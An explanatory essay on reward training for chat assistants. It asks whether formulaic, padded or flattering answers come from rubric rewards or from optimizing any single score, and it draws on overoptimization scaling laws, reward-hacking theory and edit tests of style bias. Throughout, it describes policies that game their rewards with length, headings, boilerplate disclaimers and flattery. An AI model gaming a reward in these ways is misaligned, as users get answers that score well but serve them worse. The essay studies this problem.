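# Formulaic answers from single-score rewards, and what they show about blaming rubrics

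## How answers are scored in training, and the dispute over formulaic answers

A chat assistant first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then have it answer prompts, score the answers, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may be one number for overall quality or a tally over a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Models trained this way often become formulaic. Their answers are long whatever the question, use headings and bullet points, and repeat the same hedges and the same praise for the person asking. Whether rubrics are to blame depends on how models write when their answers are scored without one. People who blame rubrics may also conclude that kindness or tact cannot be split into items for a grader to check.

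Take a parent who types five words: "My baby has a fever." Both answers below are invented illustrations. This one is typical of training on a single overall score:

> I'm so sorry your little one is under the weather, and it's wonderful that you're being so attentive! Fever can feel scary, but it is often a sign that the body is doing its job. Here is a complete guide, with sections on **Understanding Fever**, **Comfort Measures** and **When to Seek Help** […] You've got this! Would you like a printable version?

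And this one is typical of training on a rubric:

> A fever is a temperature of 38°C (100.4°F) or higher. Possible causes include viral infection, ear infection, urinary tract infection and recent vaccination. Use a digital thermometer. Offer fluids. Dress the baby lightly. Do not give aspirin. A doctor may order blood and urine tests. […] If the baby is under three months old, seek medical care at once. This is not a substitute for professional advice.

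A nurse on the telephone would ask how old the baby is, because a fever in the first three months of life needs urgent attention. The warm answer has no such question, and the thorough one gives the rule about age, but a long way down. The prompt is a real one from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one rubric-trained model's response to it, which was 10,890 characters long and was graded by a language model as failing both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

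### How an answer becomes a number

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. "The untrained model" means the policy before the reward training in question, even if it had already been trained in other ways.

The older way to score answers starts from human choices. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers collect a large number of these choices and train a reward model on them, usually a language model altered to output one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The usual assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

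P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the chances it predicts fit the annotators' recorded choices as well as possible. The data doesn't include the reasons for those choices. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the score will rise with length, whether they chose those answers because they were better or because they looked thorough.

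Developers can skip collecting choices by using an LLM judge, a language model they prompt, or sometimes train, to score or compare answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) print the prompts they used in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The simplest prompt has the judge rate overall quality from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent) and gives no criteria for a good answer. They rescale the rating to between 0 and 1 and use it as the reward. A reward model and a judge of this kind both produce a single-score reward, which is one number for the whole answer with no written list of task-specific criteria behind it.

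A rubric reward needs a list for each prompt. In the commonest version the judge checks every criterion separately, answers yes or no, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. This is additive aggregation, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. One of their example prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours, given his weight and blood values. The table shows how that prompt's rubric scores two hypothetical answers, leaving out a seventh item that carries a small penalty.

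| Criterion | Weight | Full working, no dose | Dose and one reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | met | met |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | met | not met |
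| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | met | not met |
| Reward | | 17/22 = 0.77 | 9/22 = 0.41 |

The question was how much to give, but the answer that never states the amount gets nearly twice the reward of the other. For their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the printed weights with fixed values (1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one), which give almost the same result, 0.77 against 0.39. The example is a little unfair, since a user may well want the working. But it shows how points from easy items can make up for a missing hard one, which is the mechanism critics of rubrics have in mind.

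The judge can also read the whole list of criteria and return one rating, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. The criteria are still written out separately, but none adds a fixed amount to the score. Splitting quality into separately stated criteria (itemization) is therefore a different decision from crediting each criterion separately, and much of the dispute depends on this distinction.

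### How a score changes the policy

Most of the rubric experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model being trained writes a group of answers (16 in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues), and the judge scores them all. GRPO then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Many training set-ups penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a β of zero leaves only the expected reward in the objective.

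Two other methods use the same scores or preferences differently. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The model writes n answers, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the scorer rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score r(x, y) in the preference formula above with β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is the policy's probability of writing the answer and π_ref is the reference model's. Fitting the policy to the recorded choices then raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The pairs may come from people, from a judge without a rubric, or from a judge with one. An experiment can therefore vary how answers are scored without varying how the scores change the policy,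 or the reverse.

### From box-ticking to indivisible values

The argument under test is philosophical in its conclusion and empirical in its evidence. As a reconstruction, not any one author's statement, it runs:

1. Developers split a value such as kindness into a rubric, train a policy against the rubric, and get a policy that ticks the boxes and misses the point.
2. The best explanation is that the splitting lost what the value word meant.
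3. So thick concepts resist decomposition into checkable items.

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Vayrynen (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, contrasts thick concepts with thin ones like "bad", which condemn an act but barely describe it. "Selfish" is thick because someone who calls an act selfish criticizes it and also says that the person put herself ahead of others to some significant degree. "Cruel" is also thick, as are "kind", "tactful" and "courageous", which name the sort of qualities developers would like an assistant to have.

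The premise about box-ticking has decent support. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the criteria in several rubric collections and found that about 90% of the reward weight went to presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. They suggest this is because rubric writers can list what should appear in an answer but not every way it could be bloated, tangential or subtly false. A policy can meet a safety criterion of this kind by appending a boilerplate disclaimer. They note that their analysis is correlational. Shan and Shao describe the same behaviour in general terms, as satisfying the letter of a criterion while violating its spirit.

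The premise is weaker for qualities such as kindness, where the argument most depends on it. Most of this evidence comes from medicine and science, where the rubric items mainly cover things like doses and diagnoses. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions to their rubric-writing model do mention empathy and patient-centredness, but as two possible topics in a long list. A botched answer about acidosis supports a claim about the meaning of "kind" only if we assume that things go wrong for the same reason in both cases.

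Another possible explanation is that the lists of criteria may have been badly written. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a paper on rubrics written by experts, gives the example of a user who wants to improve their Spanish. A rubric that takes the request at face value rewards lists of beginner vocabulary. The paper's remedy is to have rubric writers restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria, and then aim for the smallest meaningful unit instead of the smallest testable one. If that works, the fault lay in how the value was divided into criteria, and a more careful division might preserve it.

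The most relevant rival explanation is that optimization itself causes formulaic answers. Any score is a measurable proxy for the quality people want, and a policy under enough pressure will find ways to raise the score while the quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without an itemized rubric. Training against a single overall score therefore serves as a control. If it produces the same habits, then box-ticking after rubric training is weaker evidence that itemization destroyed a meaning, because something other than itemization can produce much the same symptom.

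The people who build rubric rewards already make half of this reply when they present rubrics as a fix for the biases of reward models. Gunjal and colleagues recommend rubrics partly because reward models trained on preferences tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* likewise describes single reward models and judges as prone to length bias and to exploitation through style.

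The reply does not rule out rubrics as a cause of formulaic answers, because training on a single score could produce similar answers for a different reason. Nor does it show that kindness can be broken down into items. Philosophers have reasons to doubt this that don't depend on language models. John McDowell, for example, argued that no purely descriptive condition could pick out just the cases to which a value word applies. The single-score case can only remove the support that the models' behaviour was meant to add to this doubt.

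### What a fair control holds fixed

Comparing a rubric-trained research model with a commercial assistant reveals very little about whether rubrics cause formulaic answers, because the two also differ in size, data, prompts and much else. A fair comparison requires training two copies of the same untrained model on the same prompts, one with a single-score reward and the other with a rubric reward.

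Both runs need the same judge, because judges are proxies too. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports training runs on HealthBench prompts in which the reward from a small judge went up while three stronger judges found that the policy satisfied less of the rubric. The small judge was giving credit for criteria that the answers did not meet. If those runs had been compared with a single-score run that used a stronger judge, a reader might have blamed the rubric for the small judge's mistakes.

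The runs should also use the same optimizer and settings, including β and the cap on answer length. They should train for the same length of time, since reward hacking tends to get worse the longer a policy trains. Even so, the same number of steps may not apply the same optimization pressure. GRPO updates the policy using score differences within a group of answers, so a group whose answers all get the same score provides no learning signal. This happened in roughly two thirds of groups in one variant in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the judge gave a single pass-or-fail verdict on a whole merged rubric. It would therefore be sensible to also compare the runs at equal distance from the untrained model.

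The extra information in a rubric is easier to overlook. A rubric gives the judge details about the particular prompt, often taken from a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model, which a bare 1-to-10 scale does not. If the rubric run comes out better, the improvement may come from that information rather than from the list. Gunjal and colleagues come close to separating the two. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and the same judge under four scoring methods: a bare rating, a rating against a reference answer, a rating with the whole rubric in view, and a weighted sum over the rubric's items. Each change adds roughly one thing. But they measured scores on HealthBench and accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, and neither gives much evidence about whether the answers had become formulaic. Testing that requires measuring style directly and using a gold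 judge, a stronger evaluator kept out of training, to check whether the gains are real.

### Three hypotheses

If itemization is the cause, a matched single-score run should keep roughly the untrained model's style, or drift from it far less than the rubric run does. The hypothesis has two versions, which predict different results for implicit aggregation, where the judge reads the same list but gives one rating. If the harm comes from scoring each item separately, implicit aggregation should remove most of it. If the harm comes from writing the value down as items at all, implicit aggregation should change little, and only removing the list should help. The argument about thick concepts depends on the second version. Evidence for the first would show a problem with adding up scores, which has no bearing on the meaning of "kind".

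The proxy hypothesis holds that optimizing any fixed stand-in for quality is enough to make answers formulaic. It predicts that both runs will become formulaic and get worse with further training, and that they will be similarly formulaic when they have moved equally far from the untrained model. Changing how the judge's verdicts are combined should make little difference, while stopping earlier, raising β or improving the judge should help. If a single-score policy stayed plain and brief through a long run without these measures, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

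Both may also contribute, with itemization changing how formulaic the answers are and in what way. Single-score training would then favor whatever impresses a reader at a glance, such as length, headings, warmth and agreement, while rubric training would favor coverage, with more named items, disclaimers and unrequested advice. Giving one overall score for the same criteria would reduce the habits without ending them. This is probably the most believable of the three explanations, but it is certainly the hardest to disprove, since any two training runs will differ somehow. It isn't worth much unless the differences are predicted in advance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a way to do that. Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, for instance by naming a checklist item without discussing it, and recorded how much each edit changed the reward. Running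 the same test under a single-score reward, with a compliment or a row of headings as the edit, would give a second set of predicted habits to compare with the trained policies.

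## What theory predicts for a single score and for a checklist

The proxy hypothesis is older than rubric training, and its best-known evidence comes from single scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that as optimization against a reward model continued, quality rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. They used no rubrics, so a list of criteria cannot explain the fall.

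### The overoptimization curve

Measuring true quality throughout the experiment would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, which they called the "gold" reward, as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels, optimized a policy against each smaller model, and scored the results with the large one.

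They measured the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R, counted from zero at the start:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the gains reverse. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward that peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, falls back to zero when d is 10, and is negative after that. The reinforcement learning curve has a similar shape but declines more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

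Random error in the proxy accounts for only part of this. Suppose the proxy equals quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. High scores are then partly due to lucky noise, and on average only half of each gain in the score is a gain in quality. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy writing answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. Their example is a reward model that has learned to favor longer answers and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They note in a footnote that in other experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers to prompts that needed short ones.

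More data moves the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain is proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%. The formula fitted their results closely, although plain log M did nearly as well. They selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training policies, so the exact form may not carry over to training.

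Dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of gold reward. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that length is only one of the features involved.

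Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve quality at a given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does for a similar effect. The fair control described earlier, which compares a single-score run with a rubric run at equal distance, therefore makes sense only if both runs use the same optimizer.

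The curve's gold standard is itself a model, so if human annotators were biased toward long answers, a gold model trained on their choices would have the same bias. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and real human intent as the main limitation of their work. The curve also measures only quality, so a policy could pass the curve's peak without becoming formulaic, or become formulaic without any fall in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example close to the second case. After a prompt revision, a judge approved 80.0% of a system's stated reasons, up from 23.1%, because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

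### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A score that is always exactly two points too high, as in a case Wahi discusses, is a harmless proxy because it still ranks every answer correctly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines how far a proxy can depart from the true reward and stay safe in this sense. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy has no such pair, so switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

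Their main theorem covers policies that choose among actions with some probability, as language models do when they sample words. It assumes a finite set of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A proxy is unhackable over all such policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

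The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and the worst policy. Suppose also that a third policy is worth the same as following the best policy 60% of the time and the worst 40% by the true reward, but only 40% and 60% by the proxy. A 50/50 mixture is then worse than the third policy by the true reward and better by the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. To avoid this, both rewards must give the same percentages for every policy, which means they rank all policies identically.

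No reward model or rubric is likely to rank every possible policy correctly, so by this standard both are hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is a weak result, since a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never find the pair of policies that the proxy misranks. If the choice is limited to a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a standard closer to what developers worry about. It starts from proxies that track the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and counts a proxy as hacked when optimizing it produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

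In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but it gets one point for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (two points against one), though it is worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3). If the kitchen were worth 2 instead, equal points would do no harm, because no choice of rooms would score higher than another while being worth less. An additive rubric with equal weights works the same way. It is safe if the items matter about equally, but misleading if one matters more than several others together, as a correct dose or an emergency referral often does.

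### What a proxy leaves out

The robot's points cover every room, even if some rooms are given the wrong number of points. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the proxy includes fewer than L of them. More of any attribute is better, but a limited resource forces trade-offs between them.

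They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because lowering an omitted attribute frees some of the resource for an attribute that counts. That minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives the person's utility below any given level. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns on each attribute are the typical way to meet the first condition.

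Their example is a recommendation feed judged on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. An optimizer rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises both evenly, and the limit forces the other two down. When all four reach 5, the total peaks at 20, but the optimizer continues because its reward is still rising. If attributes cannot go below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the others at zero, and a total of 14.1. The total rises and then falls as in the overoptimization curve, although this example involves no noise or learning.

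In a chat answer, the scarce resource is the reader's attention. Rubrics often have no criterion for brevity or for putting the urgent point first. A reward model has no list of criteria, but its score may still fail to depend on something that matters, and Gao and colleagues note the resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't remove the danger until the list is complete.

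This result applies both to a checklist that omits part of kindness and to a single score that has picked up only some of the reasons behind annotators' choices. Someone who thinks kindness cannot be broken down into items could cite it against checklists, since every list would omit something and optimization would sacrifice it, but the single score is just as vulnerable. In either case, the result requires that the omitted part compete with what the proxy rewards. Brevity clearly competes with coverage, but it is less clear that warmth does, since a kind sentence takes up little room.

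Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by revising the proxy as they go. If the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most, and the optimizer does not waste resources, small improvements in the proxy are real improvements. Gao and colleagues calculate a similar benefit from retraining the reward model during optimization. Covering the distance d in k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward, provided the constants stay the same from round to round. A list may be easier to revise, because a developer can read it and see which item to change.

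### Effort and incentives

Economists encountered these problems in employment contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which leave things out because covering everything would cost too much to write or enforce, or because the parties expect to renegotiate. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain, among other things, why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives.

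Their explanation begins with jobs that involve several tasks. In a simplified version, a worker divides effort between two tasks and earns r₁ for each unit spent on one and r₂ for each unit spent on the other. How tiring the work is depends only on the total effort, so the worker does best by putting all of it into whichever task pays more per unit. If the employer can measure only the first task, raising r₁ draws effort away from the second. The usual worry is that teachers paid for their pupils' test scores will spend time on test practice instead of on things the test misses. A fixed wage gives a weaker incentive to work, but it doesn't favor one task over another.

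For a language model, "effort" means a limited amount of training, and an easy item is one that a given amount of training improves a lot. A standard way to represent this is to write the chance that the model meets an item as p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and let training adjust θ. A small change in θ changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an item the model meets half the time and about 0.02 for one it meets 2% of the time. Training therefore improves the first item more than twelve times as fast, even if the two have equal weight. Once the model nearly always meets an item, p(1 − p) falls towards zero and further gains have to come from other items.

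### A worked example

Suppose a checklist has ten items, each worth 0.1 of the reward. One item is hard, such as making the right decision about emergency care, and the other nine are easy, such as a reminder to drink fluids. If a unit of effort raises the chance of meeting the hard item by 0.1, or the chance of meeting one easy item by 0.5, then effort on the hard item raises the expected reward by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and effort on an easy one raises it by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

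Suppose the reward is a single score, S = quality + 0.3 × length. A unit of effort adds either 0.1 to quality or 1 to length, so it raises the score by 0.1 if spent on quality and by 0.3 if spent on padding.

Both rewards favor the easier option, by 5 to 1 for the checklist and 3 to 1 for the single score. The numbers are invented, so the difference between 5 and 3 means nothing, but the single score has the same problem as the checklist even though nobody wrote a list. In theory, reweighting would fix both. The hard item on the checklist would need more than five times the weight of an easy one, and length would need a weight below 0.1 in the single score.

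*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the checklist half of this argument about medical rubrics. A weighted sum gives a fixed reward for each criterion however hard it is to meet, so the easy criteria give the most reward for the effort. The paper argues that the reward favors these criteria but doesn't prove that training will follow it. It supports the argument with the test on edited answers described earlier. Across 300 clinical cases, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. An answer with both edits could therefore score well above the original.

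### Where a sum and an overall score come apart

The two rewards differ after the first easy gains. In the ten-item example, suppose the policy starts out meeting none of the easy items. Each takes two units of effort to meet, and then the next easy item offers the same 0.05. The policy can put 18 units into the nine easy items before the hard one becomes the best remaining option. With 29 easy items, it would take 58 units. A long list can thus postpone the important decision for most of a training run.

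An overall score may stop rising with length much sooner. If a judge gives credit for only the first three units of length, then beyond that only better quality can raise the score. A good judge might also mark an answer down for rambling, which a sum can't do unless it includes a criterion against it.

This doesn't always favor the single score. A rubric reward has a ceiling, since an answer that meets every item scores 1 and extra length adds nothing. A judge's rating from 1 to 10 has a ceiling too. A reward model's output usually has none, and if the model has learned that longer is better, its score may keep rising as answers get longer. The overall score is safer only if the evaluator stops giving credit at the right point, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that learned reward models often don't.

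The sum could also explain why answers to different prompts would grow alike. The policy normally writes without access to the rubric, so answers score better on average if they cover whatever the rubric might contain. Suppose one rubric in five has an item about drinking fluids, worth 0.1. Adding a reminder to drink fluids to every answer then raises the expected reward by 0.02, provided nothing in the reward penalizes irrelevance. The same reasoning applies to disclaimers and lists of possible causes. A single score that credits praise or headings on every prompt would also produce repetition, though of different things, which fits the mixed hypothesis.

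### When criteria must hold together

A developer can keep the list and change how the verdicts combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts related criteria in groups and gives a group credit only if the answer meets all of them. If the answer meets each criterion i independently with probability pᵢ, the chance of meeting the whole group is the product of the probabilities. The credit for a small improvement in one criterion is then

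∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (W_group / W_total) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

where W_group is the group's combined weight and W_total the weight of the whole rubric. Improving a criterion is worth more when the answer is likely to meet the rest of its group.

Grouped together, the hard item and one easy item from the worked example carry 0.2 of the total weight. If the policy currently meets the hard item with probability 0.2 and the easy one with probability 0.5, a unit of effort on the hard item earns 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, the same as before. A unit on the easy item earns 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, down from 0.05, because meeting it earns nothing in the 80% of answers that fail the hard one.

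| Reward | Unit of effort on the hard part | Unit of effort on the easy part | Advantage of the easy part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over ten items | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 to 1 |
| Single score with a length bonus | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 to 1 |
| Hard and easy item together | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 to 1 |

The easy item still has the advantage, but a smaller one, which shrinks further as the hard item gets harder. If the policy met the hard item only 2% of the time and effort still raised that rate by 0.1, the hard item would earn five times as much as the easy one.

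Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose every answer that meets the hard item also meets the easy one, as when giving the right dose requires naming the drug. The chance of meeting both is then the chance of meeting the hard item, and working on the easy one does not raise that chance.

Joint credit also makes success rarer, and GRPO gets no training signal from a pair of items when every answer in a group fails it. If the policy meets one item 20% of the time and the other 50% of the time, independently, one answer in ten meets both. With eight answers per prompt, all eight then fail about 43% of the time. If credit required ten items at once, only about 11% of answers would earn it even if the policy met each item 80% of the time. Joint credit also doesn't penalize padding that no criterion mentions, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds a clause to each group of items that cancels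 the group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care.

All of this assumes the wording of the criteria stays the same. If the easy item's advantage can still fall from 5:1 to 2:1, then at least part of the trouble with checklists comes from adding up separate credits. The calculation doesn't depend on what the items mean, so it would come out the same for items about kindness as for items about fluids. The theory therefore gives some support to the version of the itemization hypothesis that blames separate scoring, but none to the version that blames writing the value down as items.

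### What theory leaves to experiment

Implicit aggregation, where a judge reads the whole list and gives one rating, has no formula to differentiate. The judge might weigh the items sensibly, count them internally, or be influenced by headings. The marginal credit for each feature depends on how the judge behaves in practice.

The same is true of any single score. The theorems don't show which easy-to-produce features a particular evaluator rewards. That depends on the annotators' choices or the judge's habits, and how easy each feature is to produce depends on what the untrained model can already do. A model that already writes fluent lists can easily add more of them. The weight of 0.3 on length in the worked example was invented, and the result depends on it. At 0.05, a unit of effort on length would raise the score half as much as a unit on quality, and training would favor the better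 answer over the longer one.

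## How reward models and judges react when only the style changes

The worked example used an invented bonus for length. Researchers can measure the real bonus without training a policy by changing one feature of an answer's style and recording how much the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran this kind of edit test on rubric rewards.

### Editing answers instead of comparing them

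An easier test is to check whether longer answers score higher in a large set of scored answers. But longer answers also tend to contain more, so a correlation between length and score may come from the content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) concludes from earlier work that part of the correlation reflects real information.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, imagine a collection of answers in which the most negative ones also contain the most typos. The difference in average score between negative and positive answers would then reflect typos as well as tone, so tone could appear to have a large effect even if the reward model doesn't respond to it.

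The quantity they want is the average effect of the feature by itself:

effect = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here y₁ and y₀ are versions of an answer to the prompt x that differ only in the feature, and E is the average over prompts. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer, with instructions to change only the feature. The model makes other changes too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrects typos, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of cleaner spelling.

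A model asked to change an answer's length may also fix its spelling, so Reber and colleagues use two rewrites. To test length, the model would lengthen a short answer and then shorten the long version, and the researchers would compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so its effect cancels out. Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score independently of the feature being tested. The first condition probably doesn't fully hold for length, because a model may add a fact when it lengthens an answer and drop one when it shortens it.

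Raw correlations and controlled edits can even give opposite results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, whose scores rise with length across a standard benchmark (rank correlation 0.27). When they padded correct solutions to maths problems, the model became less likely to score those solutions above wrong ones.

### Five habits in one experiment

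*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to test length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were short questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between two models' answers. The flattery prompts stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness prompts were questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse. GPT-4o wrote and edited the answers.

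They scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The paper's own authors judged the vagueness questions because those needed expertise.

The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about nine points either way, far less than the gap. The LLM judges differed from human choices most on length and vagueness.

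Reward models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they did not favor jargon overall, but people chose it in only 20.9%. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, while unrelated choices made at these rates would disagree on about 49%. The reward models' scores therefore carried essentially no information about when people would accept technical language.

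The result for structure was different because people preferred the more structured answer about as often as the reward models did, which scored it higher in 89.5% of pairs. The two disagreed on only about one pair in seven. The paper's printed instructions for these pairs seem to contain a copying error, because the instruction for the second rewrite is to remove agreeable language instead of formatting. If GPT-4o received that instruction, the pairs may not have isolated the effect of structure.

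The vagueness result matters most for the dispute over rubrics. GPT-4o was told to make the answer sound comprehensive by touching on a wider range of aspects without detail. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and again disagreed with people on more than half. In the example the paper prints, the specific answer discusses how newer language models changed the field, while the vague one goes through eight labelled topics, including "Objective and Significance" and "Data Utilization". The reward models may therefore have preferred vague answers partly because of their structure.

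Here, reward models with no checklist often gave credit for shallow coverage of many topics, the fault that critics expect from checklists. This makes the mixed hypothesis, which attributes breadth to rubric training and surface polish to single-score training, harder to support.

### Length and formatting in newer evaluators

Developers have done more about length than about any other habit here. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school maths problems, where a solution can get longer without getting better. Each problem had a wrong solution, a correct one, and a padded version of the correct one. The wrong and correct solutions each averaged under 200 words, and the padded version averaged 477. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

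An older model built on the DeBERTa architecture did this 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was short, which is no better than guessing. It did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was padded, so it was rewarding length. The success rates of the four newer models instead fell by 7.5 to 25 percentage points with padding. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that this overcorrected.

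Newer reward models may still reward length in ordinary conversation. Three of the four models come from a later generation of the Skywork family, and the Skywork-trained models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment favored longer answers to everyday questions. The newer generation may have fixed the problem, or padding may be easier to recognize in a maths solution than in everyday advice.

Results for LLM judges conflict. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on two kinds of answer pairs. In the first kind, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In the second, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code for headings, bold type and bullet points. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other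 one, so they run from −1 to 1.

| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

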